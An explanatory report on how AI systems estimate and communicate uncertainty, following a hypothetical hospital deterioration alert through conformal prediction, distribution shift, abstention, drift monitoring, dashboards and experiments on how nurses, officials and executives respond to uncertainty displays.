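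The 90% is an average over possible new patients and possible groups of 99. For any one group of 99, the long-run figure will usually be between 84% and 95%. The average can also hide complete failure for a minority. At Hospital B, a system that always answered "stays well" would be right for 98% of patients, beating the target, but would miss every patient in danger. Roth similarly warned that a system can meet a 95% target even if its sets never contain the right answer for a group that makes up less than 5% of the population.

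One remedy is to calculate a separate cut-off for each group, but a hospital may have few cases in some groups, and groups can overlap, as when a patient is elderly, diabetic and on a surgical ward. Roth described newer algorithms that handle overlapping groups. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can provide a guarantee for each individual without further assumptions.

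The rank argument also fails if new patients differ from the 99. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) describes models for chronic kidney disease whose prediction sets were meant to contain the right answer for 90% of patients. They did so for 97% of patients in the original data but 22% to 25% in another population. Two of the models gave almost every patient there a single answer, which looked decisive but was wrong for about three quarters of them. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of the COVID-19 period, coverage ranged from 84% to almost 100% in validation and from 12% to 100% afterwards.

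*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that the coverage guarantee fails if the images or the rates of disease change, and suggests collecting new calibration cases at each site. Pooling cases from several hospitals is a poor substitute because, as *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) points out, a surplus in coverage at one hospital can offset a shortfall at another. For example, two hospitals of equal size with coverage of 98% and 82% would average 90%.

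Hospital B can take its calibration cases from the silent run. These cases will represent its own patients until something changes, such as the hospital's blood-test routine.

### Recognising unfamiliar patients

The simplest checks are fixed rules. Since the red-team exercise, the software has blocked scores for anyone under 18 and shown a dash when a laboratory code is unknown.

For less obvious cases, the company can measure how far a patient's readings are from those of the most similar patients in the training records. It sets a limit that 1% of the held-back patients from Hospital A exceed. A lower limit would catch more unusual cases but also flag more ordinary ones. In the silent run, 300 of Hospital B's 5,000 patients (6%) exceed the limit, so the two hospitals' patients differ noticeably.

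A distance check can miss a common reading that is dangerous for a particular patient. The baby in the red team's case had a pulse of 70, which is dangerously slow for a baby but would be normal in an adult. A check of only pulse, blood pressure and oxygen might not flag this, but a rule about age would.

Low confidence may not reliably identify unfamiliar cases, because a model can be confident about them too. In experiments by Ovadia and colleagues, most methods gave high-confidence answers even for images of an entirely different kind from the training data. *Trust Issues* (2020) reached a similarly negative conclusion about tables of medical data, which are closer to the alert's inputs.

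### Declining to answer

A system that recognises an unfamiliar or doubtful case can *abstain*, or give no answer. Abstaining when confidence is low can raise accuracy on the remaining cases, but it can't remove errors the model makes with high confidence. Lehmann and colleagues found many such errors in their satellite tests. Under the heaviest cloud, accuracy averaged 15% and the models were still overconfident.

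Abstention can also make a system's results look better than they are. In the silent run, the alert catches 74 of the 100 patients with a recorded deterioration.

| | Patients | Deteriorated | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4,700 | 80 | 66 |
| Unfamiliar | 300 | 20 | 8 |
| Total | 5,000 | 100 | 74 |

If the alert gave no score to unfamiliar patients, the company could truthfully report that it caught 66 of the 80 deteriorating patients it scored, or 83%. But nurses would get alerts for eight fewer deteriorating patients. A report on a system that abstains should therefore include the patients it didn't score, and the hospital needs another way to monitor those 300 patients.

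### How often language models guess

An ordinary test gives no marks for either a wrong answer or a blank, so a model can only gain by guessing. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, deducts marks for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). When the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one, according to the firm's *AA-Omniscience* (2025).

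Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October 2026 rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a November rate of 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

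The 59% figure is not the share of all answers that are wrong. The table shows approximate results for 100 questions, calculated from the firm's published scores.

| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

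Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly but usually guesses when it doesn't have the answer. Argon gives no full answer to half the questions but is wrong on only two. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A nurse loses little if the one-line reason under an alert is blank but could lose time on a false one, so Hospital B should prefer a model that declines readily for writing these reasons.

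The rates also depend on settings and versions. Artificial Analysis gives Carbon a rate of 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with those from 2025. Developers' own figures can also change. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, describes OpenAI altering metrics for its Astra model after launch. A hospital that quotes such a figure should record the version, setting and date. It should also test the model on its own notes, since recalling facts is a different task from summarising a patient's record.

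### Monitoring for drift

*Drift* is a gradual or sudden change in a deployed model's inputs or performance. Input changes show up fastest. If the share of patients with a lactate result falls from 30% to 5% in a week, an engineer can see it without knowing any patient's outcome. For this kind of reason, *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* recommends monitoring which measurements are available.

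The number of alerts is another early sign, though a noisy one. The alert went off for 540 patients in the silent run, or about 22 of the 200 who arrive in a typical week. With only chance variation, the weekly number would usually fall between 13 and 30. A heat wave like the one in the red-team exercise would push it to about 62, well above that range. The laboratory fault would have been harder to spot. If it had affected every patient and stopped about a third of alerts, the weekly number would have fallen to 14, still within the normal range. After four weeks, the total would have been 56 instead of 86, too large a drop to explain by chance. A check for unknown codes would have found the fault on the first day.

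The outcomes that staff still have to check arrive later. The kidney study proposes tracking how often conformal sets contain the right answer, and describes a fall from 97% to 22% as an immediate signal that a model is outside its valid domain. The signal is clear, but it is delayed if staff first have to wait for a diagnosis or review notes. At Hospital B, about four of the 200 patients each week deteriorate, so a monthly figure for the share of them caught would be based on about 16 people.

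### One display for nurses and another for the director

A nurse has to decide whether to go to a particular bed. The alert could show this:

> Reassess this patient now. At this hospital, about 1 in 7 patients with this alert had a recorded deterioration. Oxygen level has fallen since 14:00. Pulse is 118. Nobody has ordered a lactate test.

When the alert abstains, the screen needs to give the reason:

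> No score is shown because this patient's readings are unlike those used to train the alert. A missing score does not mean low risk. Continue all scheduled checks.

A dashboard for the director should describe the alert as a whole and show the limits of the evidence beside the results. It doesn't need to include individual patients' readings, such as pulse.

| Item | Current entry |
|---|---|
| Recorded deteriorations caught | 74 of 100 (95% interval 65% to 82%). Suspend below 70% |
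| Surgical wards only | 9 of 15 (36% to 80%) |
| Workload | 540 alerts among 5,000 patients, or about 22 a week |
| Unfamiliar patients | 6%, against 1% at Hospital A. Caught 8 of 20 (22% to 61%) |
| Untested groups and conditions | Dialysis patients, pregnant patients, failure of the records system |
| Last independent test | Finished 5 weeks ago, on the version now installed |
| Open caveat: hot weather | The alert may flag three times the usual share of patients. Head of nursing to decide on staffing by May |
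| Open caveat: missed outcomes | The records may omit some deteriorations. Statistician to advise |

The test date needs the model version beside it, because even a recent test is out of date if it was run on an old version. Each caveat needs an owner, and a deadline if it requires a decision, or it can stay on the page indefinitely. The row on untested groups is worth showing even though it contains no numbers. A dashboard that displayed only measurements would omit dialysis patients, and the director could easily assume that someone had tested the alert on them.

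### What a traffic light loses

Many organisations reduce a page like this to red, amber or green. Suppose the light is green when the alert catches at least 70% of deteriorations. The alert gets a green light for catching 74 of 100, although the interval extends down to 65%. It would also get one for catching 7 of 10, with an interval from 40% to 89%. Catching 69 of 100 instead of 70 would turn the light red, although the evidence would be almost the same.

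A better rule would show green if the whole interval lies above 70%, red if the whole interval lies below, and amber otherwise. The alert would then be amber. But amber could mean that a large test gave a borderline result or that a tiny test gave almost no information. The hospital might respond to the borderline result by improving the alert, and to the tiny test by collecting more cases.

Combining rows makes this worse. If most of the dashboard is green, an overall green light can hide the surgical result and the dialysis patients. A fourth colour for "not tested" would help, as would showing the count beside each colour. The director also needs to know who chose the 70% threshold, since lowering it to 60% would turn the alert green without any improvement in its performance.

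### When the doubt is about the model or the measurement

The interval of 65% to 82% covers only the chance variation in which patients arrived. It assumes that the hospital's records identify everyone who deteriorated. The outside doctor found no missed cases in 200 sets of notes, but the records could still have missed up to 1.5% of the other 4,900 patients, or about 73 people.

If the alert missed all 73, it caught 74 of 173 deteriorating patients, or 43%. If it flagged all of them, it caught 147 of 173, or 85%. That range is about two and a half times as wide as the dashboard's interval, even before accounting for sampling error. Testing another 5,000 patients in the same way would narrow the dashboard's interval but would not fix this problem.

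Mukundan and colleagues describe a more general form of the problem. A rise in recorded infections may mean that more people are infected or that doctors are detecting a larger share of infections. Models built on either explanation can fit the recorded cases equally well, so comparing their accuracy on those cases can't settle which explanation is true. Reporting more decimal places or collecting more data of the same kind would only make the answer look more certain. Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether a proposed action would still be justified across the whole range of answers that remain possible.

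By that test, a trial on one ward, with nurses keeping to all their scheduled checks, could be reasonable whether the alert catches 43% or 85% of deteriorating patients. Reducing checks on patients without an alert would be dangerous at 43%. If the director wants to consider that, the most useful next step is to pay the doctor to read another 1,000 sets of notes, which would take about 167 hours. If the doctor again found nothing, the possible missed cases would fall from 73 to about 12, and the range would shrink to between 66% and 77%.

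## How users respond when uncertainty is shown

The nurses at Hospital B will read that about 1 in 7 patients with an alert had a recorded deterioration. They might use the figure, ignore it, or take it as a reason to ignore the alert. Researchers have tested similar displays with students, online workers, doctors and members of the public. These participants dealt with one case at a time, so leaders may respond differently.

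These experiments measure trust (how far people believe or follow a system), understanding (whether they read the display correctly) and decision quality (whether they make better choices). A nurse could understand what 1 in 7 means, trust the alert more as a result, and still visit the wrong patient first.

### Deciding when to salt a road

Some of the most encouraging results come from weather research in Susan Joslyn's psychology laboratory at the University of Washington. In the dissertation *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) analysed the choices of 284 students who ran an imaginary road-maintenance company for 120 winter nights. Each night they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Skipping the salt cost, on average, $6,000 times the chance of freezing, so salting was cheaper once that chance passed one in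 six (about 17%). Students who managed their budgets well earned a few real dollars.

All four groups saw a forecast temperature, and three also saw additional information. The results here are for the 150 students who started with the more accurate forecasts.

| What students saw | Average loss per night, compared with the best choices | Trust in the forecasts (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.1 |
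| Temperature and advice to salt or not | $293 | 2.2 |
| Temperature and "20% chance" of freezing | $223 | 2.6 |
| Temperature and "20 out of 100 days like this" | $205 | 2.8 |

Showing the chance of freezing cut the avoidable loss by about a third and raised trust. Neither the wording nor the advice made a significant difference, although the advice followed the 17% rule exactly.

The students still played badly. Even the best group's choices would have cost about $1,170 a night in the long run, compared with $1,000 for salting every night without looking at the forecast. The few who reported using a percentage cut-off set it at 31% on average, nearly twice the correct level of about 17%. When the chance of freezing was just above that level, students who were shown the probability salted less often than those who weren't. A nurse at Hospital B may similarly read 1 in 7 as a low risk, even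 when ignoring the alert could lead to a patient's death.

The benefit also depended on the early forecasts being accurate. Among the other 134 students, who were given less accurate forecasts at first, showing the chance of freezing made no significant difference, even after the forecasts improved. Hospital B therefore has another reason to fix the alert's faults before nurses first see it.

Simianu, Grounds and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding clinical and non-clinical decisions under uncertainty*, gave a shorter version of the game to 345 medical students and doctors and 117 other students. Showing the percentage chance saved the medical group $33 a night and the other students $64, although the medical group played better overall. But people's choices in the game didn't predict their choices in medical scenarios, so the result is weak evidence about how doctors would use a probability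 on a ward.

Showing uncertainty visually can also prompt people to look for more information. Dong and Hayes (2012), in *Uncertainty Visualizations*, asked 22 engineering designers to compare designs from real projects. One display showed when the possible values of two designs overlapped, so that nobody could yet tell which was better. The designers recognised more of the ambiguous choices when they had this display, and were more likely to plan to seek clarifying information. Without it, they didn't distinguish clear choices from ambiguous ones. These results don't show that the designers picked better designs.

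### When confidence doesn't improve the answer

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to use facts such as age and occupation to guess whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. In each of 40 cases, workers made their own guess and then decided whether to use the AI's instead. Half the workers saw the AI's confidence, stated as the number of times out of 10 it would be right about similar people.

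Workers who saw the confidence figure relied on the AI more when the figure was above 80%, while those who did not see it relied on the AI about equally in easy and hard cases. Workers who saw the figure therefore matched their trust more closely to the AI's reliability, as designers of such displays hope, but their final answers were no more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were difficult for people and the AI. Workers alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate on average at every level of confidence. A worker who saw a confidence of 55% had reason to doubt the AI but no better answer. With only nine workers in each of eight groups, the study could also have missed a small gain in accuracy.

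In the road game, a 10% chance of ice and a 30% chance called for different actions, and students couldn't tell from the temperature alone which one they faced. In the income task, the best policy was usually to accept the AI's answer whatever its confidence. So a confidence figure seems most useful when different levels of confidence call for different actions, or when users can find out something the AI doesn't know, as nurses can by examining the patient.

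When language models express doubt in words, people may simply use them less. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises research in which hedging lowered users' confidence and made them accept fewer answers, without making them more accurate. Users apparently couldn't tell which answers to doubt. It also cites work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance of an AI's answers depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the AI's stated confidence.

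Extra information can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 50% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 49% after also seeing its explanation, but their confidence rose. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they could have done better by always accepting its answer. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) raises the concern that users' confidence in their own judgment may move closer to the AI's while their ability stays the same.

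### Admitting that the evidence is weak

A caveat such as "tested at only one hospital" describes the quality of the evidence behind a figure. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, tested such statements on 6,489 British adults in three experiments. All participants read an estimate of how many people who tested positive for COVID-19 would die. Some also read that the evidence for the estimate was strong, weak or of uncertain quality. All participants then rated how trustworthy the figure was and how far they and the government should base decisions on it.

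In the first experiment, telling people that the evidence was poor slightly lowered their trust (by about a quarter of a standard deviation) and their intended use (by about a fifth of one). In the later experiments, telling people that the evidence was good raised trust in only one comparison and never significantly changed intended use. When people were told that the quality of the evidence was unknown, they reacted much as they did when told it was poor.

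People seem to assume that evidence is sound unless someone tells them otherwise. A company that admits its alert has been tested only once may lose trust, while a competitor that stays quiet about the same weakness loses none. Buyers can reduce the advantage of staying quiet by requiring every supplier to answer the same questions.

The experiments recorded what people intended to do, and no answer was right or wrong, so the results can't show whether people made better decisions. If the evidence for a figure really is weak, people should rely on it less.

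### After a forecast goes wrong

A 2024 review recommended that the Bank of England stop using fan charts, which surround a central forecast with shaded bands of other possible outcomes. In *Anchors aweigh?*, a working paper published by the Bank, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such charts when a forecast misses. They describe their sample as both 1,600 participants and 1,600 observations, but each person took part twice, so the number of people may be nearer 800.

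Participants predicted inflation in an imaginary economy over three years. They then saw the central bank's forecast, either as a single line or as a fan chart, and could revise their predictions. After that, they learned that inflation in the first year had missed the forecast, revised again, and finally saw an updated forecast. The researchers measured how far participants' predictions for the final year were from the bank's.

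At first, people who saw fan charts had inflation expectations 0.03 percentage points further from the bank's forecast than people who saw single lines. After a miss that took inflation away from the bank's longer-term forecast, the expectations of people who had seen fan charts stayed 0.05 points closer to the bank's forecast than those of people who had seen single lines. This difference was 0.12 points if the miss was large, and 0.25 if it was large and upward. It had largely disappeared once people saw the updated forecast.

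McMahon and colleagues compare the fan chart to an insurance policy, with a small drawback at the start and a larger benefit after a badly wrong forecast. LeClerc saw a similar pattern in the road game. When forecasts got worse partway through, decisions deteriorated less among students who had seen probabilities.

But following a forecaster makes sense only if its forecasts are good. The bank's forecasts in this experiment were the best possible with the information available, so participants were right to stay close to them. Nurses may also be right to stop trusting an alert that keeps missing patients.

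The researchers measured understanding separately by asking people for a range that would almost certainly contain the true figure. About two-thirds to three-quarters of the ranges were narrower than the span of the middle half of past values. Fan charts covering 90% of outcomes widened people's ranges by about a tenth of that span, but the ranges were still too narrow on average. Fan charts covering 70% had no clear effect at first.

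### Numbers, words and pictures

McMahon and colleagues chose the fan chart after testing six formats on 300 members of the public and 75 experts. About 80% of the public participants could find the central forecast in any of the formats. The table gives their estimated results on two other questions.

| Format | How easy it seemed (1 to 7) | Correctly read the probability of a given range |
|---|---|---|
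| Single line | 5.2 | Not shown in the chart |
| Fan chart | 4.4 | 50% |
| Dots for individual forecasters | 4.2 | Not shown in the chart |
| Line with outer limits | 4.0 | 17% |
| Box and whiskers | 3.9 | 42% |
| Speedometer | 3.5 | 42% |

The format people found easiest contained no information about uncertainty, yet half the public thought it showed little uncertainty. More than three-quarters gave a probability for the line or the dots, although neither chart contained one. Even with the fan chart, half the public could not read off a probability. A hospital that asked its staff which screen they preferred could easily end up with the least informative one.

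People who notice the uncertainty may also follow a good forecast less closely. Leffrang and Müller, in *Should I Follow this Model?*, asked 79 students to forecast how many hospital beds COVID-19 patients would occupy, then let them revise their answers after seeing a model's forecast. Adding a shaded 95% band to the forecast made no difference. Students' final answers were roughly 45% further from the model's forecast when it appeared as 20 possible future paths than when it appeared as a single line. The model's typical error was smaller than the students', so many of them would probably have done better to follow it more closely.

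Colours worked better in some cases and numbers in others. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, asked 104 people to choose replies to customers' emails. An AI ranked the possible replies and marked each with either a decimal number or a traffic light. For two of the ten emails, it ranked a wrong reply first and the right one second.

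In one of these emails, the top two replies scored 0.50 and 0.24, which appeared as yellow and red lights. Of the 53 people who saw numbers, 51 chose the right reply, compared with only 43 of the 51 who saw lights, perhaps because the red light put some people off it. In the other email, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both lights were yellow. Here 45 of the 51 people with lights chose correctly, compared with 35 of the 53 with numbers, possibly because the matching colours encouraged them to compare the replies themselves. Every group had an uncertainty display, so the study can't show whether either format was better than none.

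The evidence for showing uncertainty as numbers is strongest for decisions where each option has a clear downside. *Decisions With Uncertainty*, a review of weather research, concludes that numerical estimates improve precautionary decisions, but that the benefit depends critically on how the estimates are worded. People can misread even a simple range. Leffrang and Müller note that some people mistake the upper and lower limits of a temperature forecast for the day's high and low.

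### How much the display matters

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, an AI alone and the two together. People with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Experiments that displayed the AI's confidence did not have significantly better results than those that didn't, and neither did experiments that displayed explanations.

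Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. For example, one set of experiments used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identified 81% of birds correctly on their own and 90% with the AI. They detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy on their own and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

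They suggest that researchers put less effort into confidence displays. That goes further than the evidence supports, because the result comes from comparing different experiments, with different tasks and users, and averages good displays with bad ones. In the email study, for example, numbers worked better in one case and colours in another, and averaging would largely cancel out these advantages.

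The same team's *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Unlike in the earlier review, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. These comparisons are exploratory, but they suggest that Hospital B should think at least as hard about what nurses do after an alert as about how the screen looks.

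### Testing the nurses' message

The fixed "1 in 7" line can't help a nurse choose between two flagged patients, so the director considers replacing it with each patient's own estimated risk. The statistician has corrected these estimates for Hospital B and checked them against the silent run.

Forty nurses try the messages on paper. Each reads about ten pairs of past patients who set off the alert and chooses which patient in each pair to visit first. One patient in each pair later deteriorated. Half the nurses see the fixed line and half see the individual risks.

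| | "1 in 7" for everyone | Each patient's own risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the alert (1 to 5) | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Nurses who explained the figure correctly | 18 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Choices of the patient who deteriorated | 124 of 200 (62%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |

A survey of trust would have found almost no difference, and a test of understanding would have favoured the fixed line. The director chooses the individual risks because they led to better decisions, and asks for clearer wording. Nurses tested at a desk don't have other patients calling for them, as they would on a ward, so the director also plans to record which patients nurses visit first, and how quickly, once the alert goes live on one ward.

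## Whether uncertainty displays change leaders' decisions

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether AI dashboards change leaders' decisions. At Hospital B, the alert is about to go live on one ward, and in six months the medical director will have to decide whether to extend it to other wards, keep it on that one or switch it off. The director's dashboard is meant to inform decisions like this. A direct test would show a system's uncertainty to some leaders and not to others, then compare what they approved, limited or stopped. It would be hard to arrange because each organisation makes few of these decisions and probably wouldn't let researchers hide safety information from the person responsible.

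The closest evidence comes from experiments in which officials and executives judged invented or simplified cases, and from trials in which doctors saw figures about their own work. A few real decisions are also public in enough detail to show what the leaders knew.

### Officials given numbers instead of words

Intelligence analysts often describe chances in words, partly because they fear that a number would make a guess look like a measurement and embolden the reader. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether numbers have this effect on 407 people taking advanced courses for military officers and national security officials. Participants read scenarios such as a plan to rescue hostages, then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they supported acting and how strongly they supported waiting for more information. Some read that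 the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected site, while others read that there was a 65% chance.

In this scenario, numbers made people more cautious. The table shows how average support for acting changed when a percentage replaced the words.

| Group | Hostage rescue, 65% chance | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | −0.92 | −0.10 (could be chance) |
| 199 officials | −0.81 | Saw only this scenario |
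| 1,458 online workers | −0.98 | −0.45 |

The 199 officials' average support for waiting also rose from 3.14 to 4.11. But the other officials saw nine versions of the scenarios between them, and only this one produced a significant change. Since all three groups reacted to it similarly, the effect is probably real, though it may be limited to choices where the odds are middling. One possible explanation is that people take "likely" to mean more than 65%.

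The scenarios had no right answers, so the experiment can't show that the more cautious officials decided better. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that acting on incomplete information is sometimes correct.

Asking officials to produce numbers had a drawback. In a second experiment, people estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true. Those who answered in percentages were more overconfident than those who chose from seven phrases, and the effect was strongest among the least accurate participants. Hospital B should therefore take its percentages from the statistician's analysis and be wary if the director claims to be 90% sure.

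### Telling a leader whether to wait

Leaders can't judge from a probability alone how good the evidence behind it is. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) split that question into three: how reliable the evidence is, how much the analysts disagree, and whether more investigation could change their estimate. They varied all three, along with the probability itself, in scenarios given to 223 officials at the US National War College.

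Disagreement among analysts and the prospect of learning more each had a significant effect on officials' support for acting, while reliability narrowly missed significance. When analysts agreed, officials' average willingness to delay was 4.31 out of 7 if the analysts expected to learn little more, and 5.19 if they thought further investigation could change their estimate. These are modest differences in a low-stakes survey, and Friedman and Zeckhauser warn that such surveys can't reproduce the pressures of a real decision.

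They also describe a real decision that followed the same logic. In autumn 2010, intelligence officials told President Obama that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama asked for more information. Later, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was there at 95%, and the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. By spring 2011 the analysts had run out of feasible ways to learn more, and every further week raised the risk that the people in the compound would leave. Obama ordered the raid even though the analysts still disagreed.

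The director's dashboard includes an unresolved caveat that the hospital's records may omit some deteriorations. The dashboard would be more useful if it also showed how long reading more notes would take and how much that could narrow the results. The director could then weigh the downside of waiting against what the hospital would learn.

### Why an interval may not register

Dashboards usually express uncertainty as an interval, but many people barely respond to its width. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) studied 400 people at the World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank and their workshops. About 21% were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff who help run aid programmes. Participants estimated how much a programme, such as cash payments to poor families, would raise school enrolment, then saw invented study results with narrow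 intervals, wide intervals or none, and estimated again.

Vivalt and Coville compared their answers with the standard rule for combining an earlier belief with a new result:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate)

Here k = v₁/(v₁ + v₂), where v₁ is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the old belief and v₂ is that of the new result. Suppose the director expects the alert to catch 80% of deteriorating patients, with a standard deviation of 5 points, but it catches 60% in a test. If the test included 100 deteriorating patients, v₂ is about 24, k is about 0.51 and the director's estimate should fall to 70%. If it included only 10, v₂ is about 240, k is about 0.09 and the estimate should fall only to 78%.

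Participants did not distinguish enough between precise and imprecise results. They also changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad. A 95% range built from their final beliefs would have been 31% narrower than the rule justified. Policymakers started out more optimistic and more certain than researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes, but the three groups showed similar biases when they saw new results.

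The policymakers were mostly programme officers and mid-level staff, so they are a better guide to the people who brief leaders than to leaders themselves. Still, a briefer who overlooks an interval is unlikely to pass it on. Showing sample sizes is a simple remedy. People responded better to precision when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent intervals, so "74 of 100 patients" may convey precision to the director better than "65% to 82%", though the dashboard should keep both.

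Officials can also underreact to the size of a benefit. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US federal employees for the most they would pay for hypothetical programmes that differed in how many people they helped, for how long, and whether they improved final outcomes or only intermediate ones. The sample was 192 employees in 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*.

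The elasticity was 0.33, so doubling a programme's impact raised the amount officials would pay by only about 26%. Showing two similar programmes side by side increased the elasticity by 0.26, so doubling the impact raised the amount by about 50%. A calculator that converted the total cost into a yearly cost per beneficiary increased the elasticity by 0.20, although the calculator added no new information.

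Officials' answers changed when the presentation got simpler, so difficulty with the figures partly explains why they valued a small programme almost as highly as a large one. Some may also have had good reasons for doing so. Toma and Bell tested how officials responded to the size of benefits, not to uncertainty about them, and no agency spent any money as a result.

The director could use both aids. The dashboard could show the alert's results beside those of the wards' existing checks. It could also show how much nursing time the 540 alerts take for each of the 74 deteriorating patients correctly flagged. If each alert takes ten minutes, that is about 73 minutes per patient.

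### Executives and their confidence

Leaders often start out too sure of themselves. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports widespread overconfidence among about 2,000 national security officials, though two minutes of training significantly reduced it. For *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (2025), Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher collected sales forecasts from more than 6,000 American firms and rewarded accuracy. The forecasts were still inaccurate, biased and too precise, particularly at smaller firms.

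*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 300 managers and executives predicted Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Some then consulted ChatGPT, while others talked to colleagues in small groups. The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average and became less accurate, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by about $2.20 and became more accurate. ChatGPT users also gave more forecasts with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence.

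The accuracy result depends heavily on how one share happened to move, and the chatbot had no current market data. The experiment didn't test an uncertainty display, so it can't show whether a warning would have helped. The more useful finding for Hospital B is that discussion made people more cautious, so the director should go through the dashboard with colleagues, including someone who doubts the alert.

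### Doctors shown their own results

Medicine has the largest body of experiments on showing professionals data about their own performance. In "audit and feedback", someone measures a clinician's work against a standard, for example by counting how often they prescribe the recommended drug, and shows them the result. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback*, a 2026 update of a long-running review, covers 292 randomised studies, mostly of doctors.

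Feedback usually has small effects. Across 177 studies that compared feedback with no feedback, the median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ran from 0 to 8.6. A pooled estimate, which gave larger studies more weight, was 6.2 points, with a 95% interval of 4.1 to 8.2. If 60 of every 100 patients were getting the recommended treatment, feedback would typically raise that to between 63 and 66.

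Comparing clinicians with top performers or a benchmark seemed to make feedback more effective, while comparing them with the average of their peers made no significant difference. Effects were also larger when feedback included an action plan, gave data on individuals instead of teams, or involved a colleague the clinician already knew. Effects were smaller when feedback was repeated, which the reviewers had not expected, perhaps because organisations repeat feedback mainly on problems that have already resisted it. Most of these findings come from comparing different studies, so other differences between the studies could explain them.

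A doctor who learns that they order too many scans can change their next order that afternoon, and can usually tell which direction is better. The director is judging someone else's product, decides about it perhaps twice a year, and doesn't know the right answer. A leader also has to get other people to act.

Evidence on whole organisations is less encouraging. *Impact of provider feedback on quality improvement in rehabilitation services* studied institutions that received their own audit results alongside benchmarks, and found no significant progress on the measures with the most room for improvement. Earlier research suggests this may be because staff think a low score is good enough, consider the measure unimportant, or lack their organisation's support to improve it.

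### England's exam grades in 2020

A public body can know its model's error rate and use the model anyway. When the pandemic forced the British government to cancel exams in England in 2020, ministers told Ofqual, the exam regulator, to keep the national spread of grades close to that of earlier years. Teachers proposed grades and ranked their students in each subject. Ofqual's model used mainly each school's past results to predict how many of each grade the school would get, then assigned those grades in the teachers' rank order.

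Ofqual had tested the model on the 2019 results, and on average it reproduced roughly six in ten A-level grades exactly. That figure may have overstated the model's accuracy, because there were no teachers' rankings for 2019 and Ofqual used the order of students' actual exam results instead. Ofqual published the accuracy figures in its interim report on 13 August 2020, the day students received their A-level grades.

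Ofqual's model lowered nearly 40% of the grades that teachers proposed. Four days after the results came out, following protests, the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades and let students have their teachers' grade wherever it was higher.

Publication came too late for outsiders to influence the decision, but the people in charge had plenty of warning. Ofqual had its own test results, Parliament's education committee had raised concerns in July, and Scotland had scrapped its adjusted grades two days earlier. But nobody seems to have decided beforehand how accurate the model had to be for individual students. Without a standard, 60% accuracy could be accepted as the best available, especially since examiners marking the same paper can also disagree about the grade.

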